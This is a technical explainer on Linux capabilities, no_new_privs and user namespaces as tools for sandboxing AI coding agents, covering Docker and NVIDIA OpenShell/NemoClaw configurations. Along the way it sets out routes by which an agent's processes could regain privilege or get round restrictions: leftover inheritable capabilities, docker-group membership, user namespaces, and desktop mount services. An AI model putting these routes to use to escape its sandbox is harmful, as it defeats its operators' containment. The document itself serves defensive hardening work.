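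When a process tries to mount `/dev/sdb1`, the kernel checks whether it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN in its effective set, regardless of its user ID. A process with user ID 1000 passes if it has the capability, and even a root process fails without it. The check doesn't depend on whether `/dev/sdb1` is the disk the developer meant, because CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting in general, along with dozens of unrelated operations.

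The kernel normally gives root processes every capability, which lets them do everything. To predict whether a process will pass a capability check, one has to know how capabilities enter its effective set.

### The five sets

- The **effective** set contains the capabilities that the kernel uses in its checks.
- The **permitted** set contains those that the thread may move into its effective set. A program can keep a capability permitted but not effective until it needs it, so that a bug elsewhere in the program is less likely to misuse it.
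- The **inheritable** set survives execve, but it has an effect only if the new program's file also lists the capability as inheritable.
- The **bounding** set limits which capabilities a program file can grant at execve.
- The **ambient** set passes capabilities on to programs that have no special marking. Every capability in it must also be both permitted and inheritable.

A new process starts with copies of its parent's capability sets. A thread can remove capabilities from its permitted set but can't add any, and its effective set can contain only permitted capabilities. It can remove capabilities from its bounding set only if it has CAP_SETPCAP, and it can't put them back. Because an ordinary process lacks that capability, a more privileged process has to empty the bounding set before starting the ordinary one.

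A program file can have its own permitted and inheritable capability sets, and a single effective bit that determines whether the program starts with its new capabilities switched on.

### What happens at execve

When a process calls execve, the kernel works out its new sets from its old ones and those of the file. The Linux manual gives the rules as formulas. Written with "old" for the process before the call, "new" for the process after it and "file" for the program's file, they are:

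```
new ambient   = empty if the file is privileged,
                otherwise old ambient

new permitted = (old inheritable & file inheritable)
                | (file permitted & bounding)
                | new ambient

new effective = new permitted if the file's effective bit is on,
                otherwise new ambient
```

The inheritable and bounding sets stay the same. The `&` sign keeps the capabilities that are in both sets, and `|` keeps those in either. A file is privileged if it has capabilities or has the set-user-ID or set-group-ID bit set.

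The new permitted set has three possible sources, joined by `|` in the formula.

A program gains a capability from the first source only if the capability is inheritable for both the process and the program's file. Hallyn and Morgan gave a student administrator CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, which bypasses file permission checks, as an inheritable capability, and marked the `rm` file as able to inherit it. The student could then delete root's files with `rm`, but not with the deletion program `unlink`, because its file wasn't marked.

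The second source is the set of capabilities that the file grants to anyone who runs it, limited by the bounding set. `ping` gets CAP_NET_RAW this way. The bounding set does not limit the first source, so a process can gain a capability that its bounding set lacks. This can happen when someone empties the bounding set but not the inheritable set.

The third source is the ambient set, which carries over unless the file is privileged. The bounding set doesn't limit it either, but removing a capability from the inheritable set also removes it from the ambient set. Clearing the inheritable set therefore eliminates both sources.

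The old permitted set doesn't appear in these formulas, so if an ordinary user's process holds CAP_NET_RAW and starts an ordinary program, the new program doesn't get that capability unless it was ambient.

**User ID 0.** Most programs have no file capabilities, so under these rules alone even root would lose its privileges on starting one. To preserve the traditional behaviour, the kernel makes an exception. If the real user ID (who started the process) or the effective user ID (whose access it has) is 0, the kernel treats the file's permitted and inheritable sets as full. If the effective user ID is 0, it also treats the file's effective bit as on. The formulas then reduce to:

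```
new permitted = old inheritable | bounding
new effective = new permitted
```

A root process that clears only its permitted set therefore normally gets all its capabilities back when it next starts a program. To prevent this, it also has to clear the bounding and inheritable sets. Alternatively, it can use per-thread flags called securebits to turn off the special treatment of root, and it can lock these flags so that its descendants can't turn that treatment back on.

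The same exception applies to set-user-ID programs owned by root, such as `sudo`, because they run with an effective user ID of 0. If an ordinary user starts such a program and its file has capabilities attached, the kernel uses those capabilities instead of treating the sets as full.

### A setuid-root program, three times

Suppose a user with ID 1000 starts a setuid-root program that has no file capabilities. The user's permitted, effective and ambient sets are empty, so the program's capabilities depend only on the bounding and inheritable sets.

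Docker runs programs in containers, which are groups of processes with their own view of the files, network and other processes. Red Hat's *Linux Capabilities* describes how Docker starts a container with a default selection of capabilities, which the user can change. Inside such a container, the process's status file under `/proc` shows the bounding set as the hexadecimal number `a80425fb`. Each bit in this number stands for one capability. According to Debian's *capabilities.go*, a table of these numbers in program code, CAP_CHOWN is bit 0 and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE is bit 1. Reading the number from its right-hand end gives 14 capabilities:

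| Two digits | In binary | Bits that are on | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fb` | 11111011 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | CAP_CHOWN, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, CAP_FOWNER, CAP_FSETID, CAP_KILL, CAP_SETGID, CAP_SETUID |
| `25` | 00100101 | 8, 10, 13 | CAP_SETPCAP, CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, CAP_NET_RAW |
| `04` | 00000100 | 18 | CAP_SYS_CHROOT |
| `a8` | 10101000 | 27, 29, 31 | CAP_MKNOD, CAP_AUDIT_WRITE, CAP_SETFCAP |

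CAP_SYS_ADMIN is bit 21, which is off. The short formula gives these results for three different starting points:

| Bounding set | Inheritable set | Effective user ID afterwards | Capabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's 14 | Empty | 0 | Docker's 14 |
| Empty | Empty | 0 | None |
| Empty | Docker's 14, left over | 0 | Docker's 14 |

With Docker's default bounding set, the program runs as root with 14 of the 41 capabilities. For example, if the user runs sample command 5, `sudo` starts `mount` as root, but `mount` can't attach the disk because CAP_SYS_ADMIN is missing. Inside the container, the program can still use CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE to read and change any file, subject to other limits such as read-only mounts, and CAP_KILL to stop other users' processes.

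Giving an old program only some of root's capabilities is risky, because many old programs never check whether a privileged step has succeeded, as it always did for root. Hallyn and Morgan describe such a flaw in the mail program sendmail, which ran as root and switched to an ordinary user before starting another program. An ordinary user could start sendmail without one capability, and sendmail then ran the other program as root while treating it as the user's. The kernel's developers stopped users from doing this, but a reduced bounding set can recreate the same situation.

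Hallyn and Morgan proposed that execve should fail if a file is marked to start with its capabilities active and the process can't get all of them. Linux now does this for files with attached capabilities. The check doesn't cover setuid-root programs without file capabilities, which still start with whatever capabilities the bounding set allows.

If both sets are empty, the program gets no capabilities, but it still has root's user ID. Root owns most of the system's files, and the permission bits usually let a file's owner write to it. Hallyn and Morgan warn that an "impotent root user" can still do a lot of damage by altering files in `/etc` and `/proc`. `sudo` would probably stop with an error, because it needs CAP_SETGID to change its list of groups. But a simpler program that writes to a file the user chooses would be dangerous, because it could overwrite a system configuration file without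 any capabilities.

**With leftover inheritable capabilities**, the setuid-root program gets the same 14 capabilities as in the first case even though the bounding set is empty, because they come from the inheritable set. Capabilities can be left there when a process changes from root to an ordinary user, since the kernel by default clears the permitted, effective and ambient sets, but not the inheritable one.

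Before version 20.10.14, Docker's engine started containers with a non-empty inheritable set, according to NVD's *CVE-2022-24769*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. An ordinary user in such a container could gain capabilities from files with matching inheritable capabilities. Docker's *CVE-2022-24769* adds that the user could gain only capabilities in the container's bounding set, which root in the container could already have. However, a program in the container that tried to give up its privileges by emptying only the bounding set would have ended up in the third case.

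Hallyn and Morgan therefore empty both sets. A process can clear its inheritable set without privilege, but it can't add back a capability missing from both sets.

### Adding no_new_privs

Setting the no_new_privs flag is a simpler way to stop execve from granting privileges. Since Linux 3.5, any process can set it without CAP_SETPCAP or any other privilege. According to the Linux kernel documentation, once the flag is set, the set-user-ID and set-group-ID bits no longer change the process's IDs.

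In the three cases above, the process therefore keeps user ID 1000, and the special treatment of root doesn't apply. The file has no capabilities of its own, so its permitted and inheritable sets are empty. The ambient set was empty from the start. The new permitted set is empty in all three cases:

```
new permitted = (old inheritable & empty) | (empty & bounding) | empty
              = empty
```

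The leftover inheritable capabilities no longer matter, because no file can activate them. The program also lacks root's user ID, so it can't change root's files as their owner. If the program is `sudo`, it exits with an error because it isn't running as root, even on a machine where `sudo` asks for no password.

no_new_privs doesn't remove privileges that a process already has. A process that is already root with 14 capabilities can set the flag and pass both its user ID and its capabilities on to the programs it starts. The flag also covers only execve. A process with CAP_SETUID can still change its user ID with a system call, and any process can still ask a privileged service to act on its behalf if the service accepts its requests. For an agent that runs as an ordinary user, the flag closes the route through `sudo` and leaves the agent with everything the developer can do without it.

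### Capabilities inside a user namespace

Hallyn and Morgan concluded in 2008 that a process with empty bounding and inheritable sets could never regain privilege. User namespaces mean this is no longer true in every sense. A user namespace is a group of processes with its own numbering of user IDs and its own scope for capabilities. Linux has let ordinary processes create one since version 3.8, although some systems restrict this.

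A process that creates a user namespace receives all capabilities inside it and has none outside it. An empty bounding set doesn't prevent this, because the capabilities come from creating the namespace rather than from a program file. The no_new_privs flag doesn't prevent it either, because it applies only to execve. The process normally also maps its own user ID to 0 inside the namespace, because otherwise it would lose its new capabilities the next time it executed an ordinary program.

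Capabilities held in a user namespace apply only to resources that belong to that namespace. Other kinds of namespace isolate the hostname, the network interfaces or the list of mounted filesystems, and each belongs to the user namespace its creator was in at the time. When a process tries to change its hostname, the kernel checks whether the process has CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns that hostname setting. A process can therefore create a private hostname and change it without affecting the rest of the machine.

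The Linux manual's *user_namespaces(7)* gives the limits for mounting:

| Operation | Are capabilities in a new user namespace enough? |
|---|---|
| Make an existing directory visible at a second path | Yes, in a mount namespace that it owns |
| Mount a temporary filesystem held in memory | Yes, in a mount namespace that it owns |
| Mount a filesystem from a disk | No |
| Set the system clock | No |
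| Load code into the kernel | No |
| Create a device file | No |

The last four affect the whole machine, and the kernel requires the relevant capability in the initial user namespace, the one that exists when the machine starts. So `mount /dev/sdb1 /mnt` fails even for a process that is root with all 41 capabilities in another user namespace.

File access follows a similar rule. For permission checks, the kernel translates the process's user ID to its value in the initial namespace. If user ID 0 inside the namespace maps to 1000 outside, the process has the file access of user 1000. It can't read files that only root outside the namespace may read, but it can still read the developer's SSH keys. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets it bypass permission checks only on files whose owner and group are both mapped into the namespace.

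The separation between a user namespace and its parent depends on the rules for mapping user IDs between them. Before Linux 5.12, a root process without CAP_SETFCAP, the capability to attach capabilities to files, could create a user namespace whose root user mapped to root in the parent. The process had CAP_SETFCAP inside the new namespace, and the capabilities it attached to a file there also took effect in the parent. The kernel now requires CAP_SETFCAP to create such a mapping.

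Sandbox programs use user namespaces to restrict a process's view of the filesystem without needing root. But user namespaces also let an ordinary process reach kernel code that previously only root could use, so more attackers can exploit a bug in that code.

### Why CAP_SYS_ADMIN is nearly root

Splitting root's power limits the damage from a compromised program only if the pieces are small. Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counted how often the kernel's source code referred to each capability. In Linux 3.2, CAP_SYS_ADMIN accounted for 451 of 1,167 uses (39%). Device drivers and code for different processors might have inflated the figure, but when Kerrisk excluded the drivers and all but one processor family, the share was still 30% (167 of 552), up from 16% (23 of 147) in Linux 2.2. In a 2019 update in LWN's *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"*, he put the overall share in Linux 5.2 at just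 over 45%.

Kerrisk blames the way people develop Linux. Developers chose capabilities without coordination and with little guidance. A developer who added an administrative feature would see CAP_SYS_ADMIN, whose name seemed to fit any such feature, and use it. Many privileged programs therefore need CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which allows so much that an attacker who controls one of these programs has several ways to get the rest of root's power.

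The share of uses measures breadth and not danger, since a single check can guard a harmless operation or the whole machine. A review by Brad Spengler, a security developer, looked at danger directly. As LWN's *Spengler* (2011) summarizes it, 20 of the 35 capabilities that then existed could lead to full root privileges. The manual's descriptions make some of the reasons clear:

- CAP_SETUID lets a process change its user ID to 0. When it next starts a program, the kernel fills its permitted set up to the bounding set.
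- CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets it change any file, including those that determine who may log in as root.
- CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets it control other processes, including ones that run as root.
- CAP_SYS_MODULE lets it load code into the kernel, which enforces all the other limits.

The first two are among the 14 capabilities Docker grants by default. In a container, the bounding set still limits what the process can gain by becoming root, and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE applies only to files visible inside the container. On an ordinary machine with a full bounding set, either capability can be enough to take over the system.

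Readers of LWN disagreed about how much this matters. Some pointed out that Spengler assumed an attacker who could run any code in the privileged program, while many bugs give less control. For example, a bug might only let an attacker choose which file a program overwrites. If that program has CAP_SETUID but runs as an ordinary user, the attacker can't overwrite root's files and has no direct way to use CAP_SETUID. Some of Spengler's routes also depended on circumstances, such as an administrator typing a password. One critic replied that a capability is no improvement if an attacker can eventually turn it into full root.

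Both sides are partly right about coding agents. An agent can normally run any code it writes, so Spengler's assumption fits an agent that follows an attacker's instructions. An agent that makes an honest mistake is different, because it isn't trying to use one capability to gain another. A reader of Kerrisk's article used capabilities to prevent a process from accidentally using a privilege he had never meant it to have.

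Hallyn (2012) named another advantage of file capabilities over setuid root in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, a reply to Kerrisk. Under the execve formulas, a program that gets a capability from its file normally loses it when it starts another program. An attacker who makes the program start a shell therefore doesn't get a privileged shell from that step alone. This helps against simple attacks, but an attacker who can run code inside the program can use the capability before starting another program.

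Kernel developers have moved some powers out of CAP_SYS_ADMIN, starting shortly before Kerrisk wrote his article:

| New capability | Linux version | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_SYSLOG | 2.6.37 | Privileged operations on the kernel's log |
| CAP_PERFMON | 5.8 | Performance monitoring |
| CAP_BPF | 5.8 | Privileged use of BPF, which runs small checked programs inside the kernel |
| CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE | 5.9 | Saving a running process and restoring it later |

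For the last three, the kernel still accepts CAP_SYS_ADMIN so that older programs continue to work. A monitoring tool can now run with CAP_PERFMON alone, but a program that has CAP_SYS_ADMIN can still do everything it could before.

Some of Kerrisk's readers had reservations about splitting capabilities further. One argued that forty capabilities that can each be used to gain root are no better than one, and that developers should separate only powers that are safe on their own. Another preferred putting new features under CAP_SYS_ADMIN, because administrators already treat it as dangerous. If developers instead added a new power to an existing capability that seemed harmless, every container with that capability would gain the power at the next kernel update.

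The manual now advises kernel developers to avoid CAP_SYS_ADMIN if they can, and says it can plausibly be called "the new root". It also advises against creating capabilities that cover a single feature, partly because the kernel has room for only 64. Mounting still requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so an administrator can't let an agent's process mount a disk itself without also granting the capability's other powers.

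## Removing capabilities from an agent's processes

A coding agent rarely needs any Linux capabilities, so the program that starts it can usually remove all of them. The program has to follow a certain order, because emptying the bounding set and changing the group and user IDs all require capabilities that it loses along the way.

### The steps in order

Suppose a startup program runs as root and has to launch the agent as user 1000.

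1. The program finishes all setup that needs root, such as mounting directories and configuring the network.
2. It empties the bounding set. This requires CAP_SETPCAP, which the program loses when it stops being root. Emptying the set doesn't take away capabilities the program already holds, so it still has CAP_SETGID and CAP_SETUID for the next step.
3. It replaces its list of extra groups, then its group ID, and finally its user ID. The groups come first because changing them requires CAP_SETGID, and the change of user ID clears the permitted, effective and ambient sets.
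4. It clears the inheritable set, which the change of user ID leaves alone. It also clears the ambient set, in case anything is left there.
5. It sets no_new_privs. Doing this before the setup was finished could have broken a setup program that gets its privileges from a set-user-ID bit or from file capabilities.
6. It calls execve to start the agent.
7. A process started by the agent reads `/proc/self/status` to confirm the result.

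Step 2 must cover every capability the running kernel supports. A startup program with a fixed list written before Linux 5.8 would leave CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON in the bounding set. According to the Linux manual, `/proc/sys/kernel/cap_last_cap` contains the number of the highest capability, so the program can remove every capability up to that number.

In step 3, the program has to change its real, effective and saved user IDs. If only the effective ID changes, the kernel clears the effective set but not the permitted set, and the process can switch back to root. A securebits flag can also make a process keep its permitted capabilities when it stops being root, so the startup program has to leave that flag off.

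Swapping steps 2 and 3 causes a fault that is easy to miss. Suppose the startup program runs as root in a Docker container with the default 14 capabilities. If it changes to user 1000 first, it loses CAP_SETPCAP, and its attempt to empty the bounding set fails. If it ignores the error, the agent starts with an empty effective set and seems to have no privileges. But the 14 capabilities are still in the bounding set, and the agent could regain them by running a setuid-root program. Setting no_new_privs would prevent that, which is a good reason to set it as well as emptying the bounding set.

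The order is less strict elsewhere. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, used a slightly different sequence in mid-2026. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, it set `no_new_privs` right after the privileged setup and before changing user, which works because the flag doesn't stop a program from changing its own user ID. OpenShell restricted file access only after changing user, because looking up the new user requires `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/group`, which the restrictions might block.

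### Checking the result

After all the steps, the relevant lines of the status file should look like this:

```
Uid:        1000 1000 1000 1000
Gid:        1000 1000 1000 1000
Groups:     1000
CapInh:     0000000000000000
CapPrm:     0000000000000000
CapEff:     0000000000000000
CapBnd:     0000000000000000
CapAmb:     0000000000000000
NoNewPrivs: 1
```

The five lines that begin with "Cap" show the inheritable, permitted, effective, bounding and ambient sets. For an ordinary program on a developer's laptop, all of these except the bounding set are normally zero. The bounding set is typically `000001ffffffffff`, meaning all 41 capabilities, and NoNewPrivs is 0. On a laptop, the procedure therefore only limits the privileges the agent could gain later.

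`/proc/self` refers to whichever process reads it, so the test has to run the way the agent's commands run. The simplest way is to have the agent read its status file with its shell tool. A developer who checks from another terminal sees only that terminal's privileges. If the harness puts extra restrictions on shell commands, as Codex does, the harness's own status file may show more privileges than its commands have.

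The removal is worth checking even when other software does it. yawkar's *[youki] Fixing bounding capabilities leak when `config.json` omits the capability set* describes a bug in youki, a program that starts containers. If the configuration file didn't list any capabilities, youki left some in the bounding set.

### Removing capabilities from a container

Docker can carry out most of the procedure before the first program in a container starts. The hardened configuration in Anthropic's deployment guide includes these options:

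```
docker run \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  agent-image
```

The first option removes every capability, the second sets no_new_privs, and the third starts the container as user 1000 with group 1000. Other options in the full command restrict files, the network and system calls.

`--cap-drop ALL` works best with `--user`. Without `--user`, many images start as root, and a startup script meant to switch to an ordinary user can't, because Docker has removed CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID. The script then either stops with an error or, if it doesn't check for the failure, runs the agent as root.

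These options aren't part of the image. NVIDIA's documentation for NemoClaw, its software for running OpenClaw and other agents under OpenShell, warns that a Dockerfile (the recipe for building an image) cannot enforce `--cap-drop`. A container started from the same image without the option gets the default capabilities, which vary. Docker grants 14, but Red Hat says the specification for the lower-level program runc keeps only three.

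### NemoClaw's list of ten

An administrator can also remove capabilities from a list and leave the rest until later. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening* describes how an earlier version of NemoClaw did this. The container started as root, and its startup script removed ten capabilities from the bounding set:

- CAP_SYS_ADMIN and CAP_SYS_PTRACE
- CAP_NET_RAW and CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE
- CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, CAP_FSETID and CAP_SETFCAP
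- CAP_SYS_CHROOT, CAP_MKNOD and CAP_AUDIT_WRITE

Docker's default set doesn't contain CAP_SYS_ADMIN or CAP_SYS_PTRACE, so in a default container only the other eight make a difference. In the hexadecimal notation that the status file uses, the subtraction is:

```
Docker's default      a80425fb    14 capabilities
the eight removed     a8042412     8 capabilities
remaining             000001e9     6 capabilities
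```

The hexadecimal number `1e9` is 111101001 in binary. Bits 0, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 are set, and they stand for CAP_CHOWN, CAP_FOWNER, CAP_KILL, CAP_SETGID, CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETPCAP.

The script still needed some of these six. It used CAP_SETGID and CAP_SETUID to start the agent and its gateway as separate ordinary users, and CAP_SETPCAP to remove more capabilities from the bounding set. The script made the first removal with `capsh --drop`, which takes capabilities out of the bounding set, according to Linux man-pages' *capsh(1)*. When `capsh` then starts another program as root, that program gets only the capabilities still in the bounding set (assuming the inheritable set is empty). If the first removal had included CAP_SETPCAP, the next program couldn't have removed any more.

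The six remaining capabilities are powerful. A process with CAP_CHOWN can take ownership of other users' files, and one with CAP_FOWNER can change their permission bits, so removing CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE achieves little while either of these remains. The second removal matters more than the first. NemoClaw made it with the `setpriv` program when it switched users, so the agent started with no capabilities and no way to regain the six.

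NVIDIA calls the removal "best effort". If `capsh` or CAP_SETPCAP was unavailable, the script logged a warning and continued with the container's existing capabilities. If `setpriv` was missing, the script switched users with a simpler program, gosu. Switching users would still have removed the agent's active capabilities, but the six would probably have stayed in the bounding set.

An administrator could set `NEMOCLAW_REQUIRE_CAP_DROP=1` to prevent the agent from starting unless the script had confirmed that the dangerous capabilities were gone. NVIDIA left this off by default because many systems, including many cloud machines and Docker Desktop, can't drop capabilities. That is understandable for software that has to run on many kinds of systems, but it meant that two users of the same version could have different protection, and only a line in a log would show the difference.

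### Shells that start somewhere else

Removing capabilities from one process affects only that process and its descendants. OpenShell lets a user open another shell in a running sandbox with `openshell sandbox connect`. NemoClaw's startup script isn't the parent of that shell, so the shell doesn't inherit the script's changes. The strict setting therefore covered only the agent's process tree.

alangou (2026), in *fix(supervisor): drop sandbox child capability bounding set*, proposed a fix on June 25. This was pull request 2001 for OpenShell, and it was meant to close issue 1452, a request for control over a sandbox's capabilities. The fix moves the removal into OpenShell's supervisor, the program that starts both the agent and the connected shells. The supervisor empties the bounding set after changing groups and just before changing the user ID.

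alangou calls it a "defense-in-depth fix", probably because OpenShell was already setting no_new_privs, which would have stopped a shell from regaining capabilities through execve. The fix adds a second obstacle in case the first is missing.

The first version didn't work with OpenShell's setup for Podman, an alternative to Docker. That setup had removed CAP_SETPCAP from the supervisor as a precaution, so the supervisor couldn't empty the bounding set, but the new function reported success anyway and the shell started. The accompanying test wouldn't have caught the problem because it was skipped when CAP_SETPCAP was missing. A reviewer, elezar, suggested either letting the supervisor keep CAP_SETPCAP until it had prepared the child or refusing to start the child unless its bounding set was empty. alangou made changes in response. On June 29 the pull request was still open, with automatic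 merging turned on.

NVIDIA has since made OpenShell responsible for the capabilities of the agent, connected shells and other commands run in the sandbox, according to its *Review Sandbox Hardening*, which describes a later version of NemoClaw. NemoClaw's startup script still removes capabilities itself, but only when someone starts the container as root without OpenShell. If the script has to change user and `setpriv` is missing, it now stops instead of starting the agent as root. NVIDIA lists adding a second capability removal to the startup script as a common mistake, because the two sets of rules can become inconsistent over time.

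The latest OpenShell documentation describes a stricter design, in which the runtime starts as an ordinary user and, before launching the agent, confirms that its capability sets are empty and that no_new_privs is on. Because there are no privileges to drop inside the sandbox, they can't be dropped in the wrong order.

The drawback of starting without privileges is that the supervisor, the gateway and the agent now share one user ID, because starting them under different IDs would require CAP_SETUID. NVIDIA acknowledges that the agent can therefore send signals to the other two or impersonate them. Anyone who needs separate users has to start the container as root, outside OpenShell, and follow the older procedure.

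### Containers that set up their own firewall

A container's startup script sometimes writes firewall rules that let the agent reach only a few servers, such as a package registry and the model provider. Writing those rules requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, which `--cap-drop ALL` removes. An administrator could restore that one capability, but an agent that holds it can delete the rules. CAP_NET_ADMIN also lets a process change routing tables, configure network interfaces and capture traffic meant for other machines.

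A second conflict arises if the container starts as an ordinary user and the script relies on `sudo`. The `no_new_privs` flag stops `sudo` from becoming root, so the script fails. Removing the flag makes the script work but also lets the agent use `sudo`, so the `sudo` configuration then has to allow only that script.

There are three reasonable ways to solve this problem. In the first, the startup program begins as root with CAP_NET_ADMIN, writes the rules, and then follows the procedure above, which also requires CAP_SETPCAP, CAP_SETGID and CAP_SETUID. The agent ends up with no capabilities, but the container's configuration still grants all four. If someone later opens a root shell with `docker exec`, Docker applies that configuration, and the shell can change the firewall. OpenShell's connected shells have the same weakness, although here a person outside the container has to open the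 shell.

The second way is to have a program outside the container or sandbox configure the network inside it. The mid-2026 version of OpenShell did this. Its supervisor created a separate network for the sandbox, where the agent could reach only a proxy that checked each connection. The supervisor started the agent without CAP_NET_ADMIN, so the agent could list its network interfaces but not change them.

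Anthropic's guide describes a setup without the firewall. The option `--network none` cuts the container off from the network, and a proxy on the host passes on permitted requests through a socket file that the administrator mounts in the container. Nothing inside the container needs CAP_NET_ADMIN because there is no network to configure. This seems the cleanest solution, but it only works for programs that use the proxy. For example, Node.js's built-in function for web requests ignores the usual proxy settings by default, so an `npm test` that relies on it may fail until the developer changes a setting. Anthropic suggests firewall rules as one way to redirect such traffic, but setting them up requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, so the administrator should do it outside the agent's container.

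### What removal blocks

Removing capabilities matters when the agent would otherwise have them, because it either runs as root or can become root through a program such as `sudo`.

| Blocked operation | Capability | In Docker's default set? | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting a disk | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | No | Use disks that are already mounted |
| Changing the firewall or routes | CAP_NET_ADMIN | No | Make any connection the current rules allow |
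| Tracing other users' processes | CAP_SYS_PTRACE | No | Usually trace some of its own user's processes |
| Sending raw packets | CAP_NET_RAW | Yes | Make ordinary network connections |
| Overriding file permissions | CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | Yes | Use every file its user may use |
| Stopping other users' processes | CAP_KILL | Yes | Stop its own user's processes |
| Switching to another user's identity | CAP_SETUID | Yes | Act as its own user |

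Docker's default settings already block the first three, so `--cap-drop ALL` changes less than its name suggests for an agent that runs as root in a container. It mainly helps in containers with several users, where it stops the agent from reading another user's private files or acting as that user. It changes much more in a container started with extra privileges, for example to make a firewall script work.

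The capability for using raw packets, CAP_NET_RAW, is narrow. It lets a program construct its own network packets, which an attacker could use to impersonate another machine on the same network. Removing it does not stop a program from sending a stolen key to a website, because an ordinary outgoing connection requires no capability.

Removal also has drawbacks. The agent can't install system packages with `sudo apt install`, so the developer has to put them in the image beforehand. Tests that need to mount a filesystem or create a network interface will fail, and an agent that doesn't know why may waste time trying to repair working code. Stating in the project's instructions for agents that the agent has no root access would help.

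### The five commands without capabilities

On a laptop, the agent runs under the developer's user account, whose programs normally have no capabilities. The first four sample commands don't try to gain any, so the restriction doesn't change how they behave.

The code that `npm test` runs can no longer become root through `sudo`, but it can do anything else the developer can. Running `rm -r "$OUT"/*` with `OUT` unset still deletes the developer's files.

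The result differs if the agent runs as root in a container. With its default capabilities, root can delete nearly everything in the container. Without capabilities, it can still delete most system files, because root owns the directories that contain them. But it can't delete files from a home directory that belongs to user 1000, unless the directory's permissions let other users write to it. Running the agent as user 1000 instead would protect the system files but leave that user's files exposed.

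On the laptop, these restrictions affect only `sudo mount /dev/sdb1 /mnt`. The command fails if no_new_privs is on, or if the bounding and inheritable capability sets are empty. It fails even if the command gate approved it, or if it runs from a script the gate never read.

The disk may still get mounted, though, because many desktop systems have a background service that mounts removable disks for whoever is logged in. That service has its own privileges and its own rules for accepting requests. After the `sudo` error, an agent might try the service next without meaning any harm, since it's the normal way to mount a USB stick.

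### Powers that don't depend on capabilities

An agent without capabilities keeps all of its user's access, including the developer's files, SSH keys, cloud credentials and network connections. It may also gain more access through other programs. On many development machines, the developer belongs to the `docker` group, whose members can tell Docker's background service to start containers. That service runs as root and can give a new container access to the whole disk, so an agent that stays in the group can get the effect of root without holding a capability or running `sudo`. Step 3 therefore replaces the list of extra groups as well as changing the user ID. Mounting Docker's socket inside the agent's container creates the same problem.

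Root without capabilities still owns most system files, so in a container it can replace programs in `/usr/bin` and edit the list of users in `/etc/passwd`. The damage may stay inside the container, but root there normally has the same user ID as root on the host, so it can write to root's files in a host directory that the administrator has mounted. Anthropic's guide offers several remedies: `--user` avoids root, `--read-only` prevents changes to the container's own files, and `--userns-remap` maps root in the container to an ordinary user on the host.

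**User namespaces.** In a new user namespace, an ordinary process receives capabilities that let it set up a private network with its own firewall. It can then send requests to parts of the kernel's firewall code that normally only root can use. A serious bug in that code may let the process take over the kernel, and with it the whole machine. This risk matters for an agent that runs an attacker's code, but hardly matters for one that only makes honest mistakes.

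Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces for this reason. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 withholds the capabilities inside a new user namespace unless a security profile permits the program to use them. Administrators on other systems can set the maximum number of user namespaces to zero, but browsers and many sandbox programs use user namespaces for protection, so a complete ban can weaken that protection. Ubuntu's approach exempts named programs, but the safety of the restriction then depends on what those programs let others do.

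A sandbox can also forbid new namespaces after finishing its own setup. According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenShell blocks the agent's system calls to create a user namespace. Blocking them has little effect on most coding work, though a test suite that starts a browser may need to turn off the browser's own sandbox.

Two patches proposed for the Linux kernel, *[RFC PATCH v1 10/11] samples/landlock* and *[RFC PATCH v1 11/11] landlock*, would allow finer control by extending Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process restrict itself and its children without being root. A process could specify which kinds of namespace it may create and which capabilities it may use, even inside a user namespace. In one example, a program may create user namespaces and private hostnames but not private networks. Creating another user namespace wouldn't remove the restriction, because Landlock's checks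 don't depend on namespaces. A developer could then, without an administrator's help, start an agent that can use user namespaces but can't reach the kernel's firewall code through them.

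## What a sandbox adds

Suppose a project's test file reads the developer's SSH key and sends it to a server on the internet. The gate has approved `npm test`, the agent's processes hold no capabilities, and no_new_privs is on. The theft still succeeds, because neither reading the key nor sending it requires a capability, and the gate never read the test file.

A useful test of any limit is whether it holds against arbitrary code, meaning anything an attacker who knows about the limit could write. An empty capability set passes this test for mounting a disk, because the kernel refuses the mount call no matter which program makes it. It doesn't stop the code from accessing the user's own files or opening network connections. A command gate stops none of these actions once it approves a command that runs project code. The gate could refuse all such commands, but then the agent couldn't test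 its work.

Sandboxing was needed before coding agents existed. Emilua's *Software sandboxing* (2025) gives the example of Firefox, which runs copy-protection plugins from other companies and shouldn't give them access to every file in the user's home directory. File permissions don't help because they are a tool for administrators, not for programs like Firefox. Under the definition Emilua takes from a 2009 talk by Julien Tinnes and Chris Evans, sandboxing lets a program restrict a process's privileges without administrative authority over the machine. Linux now has several features that let programs do this, each controlling something different.

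### Files

A process's mount namespace determines which files it finds at each path. In a new mount namespace, a sandbox program can build a different directory tree without affecting other processes. Bubblewrap is a small program that does this for ordinary users, with the help of a user namespace. If Node.js and npm are under `/usr`, a command like this one could run a project's tests:

```
bwrap \
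  --unshare-all \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --bind /home/dev/shop /home/dev/shop \
  --chdir /home/dev/shop \
  npm test
```

Bubblewrap starts with an empty in-memory filesystem. `--ro-bind` mounts `/usr` in it read-only, and `--bind` mounts the project with write access. Bubblewrap then makes this tree the root directory, detaches the old root, drops the capabilities it received from the user namespace, and starts npm.

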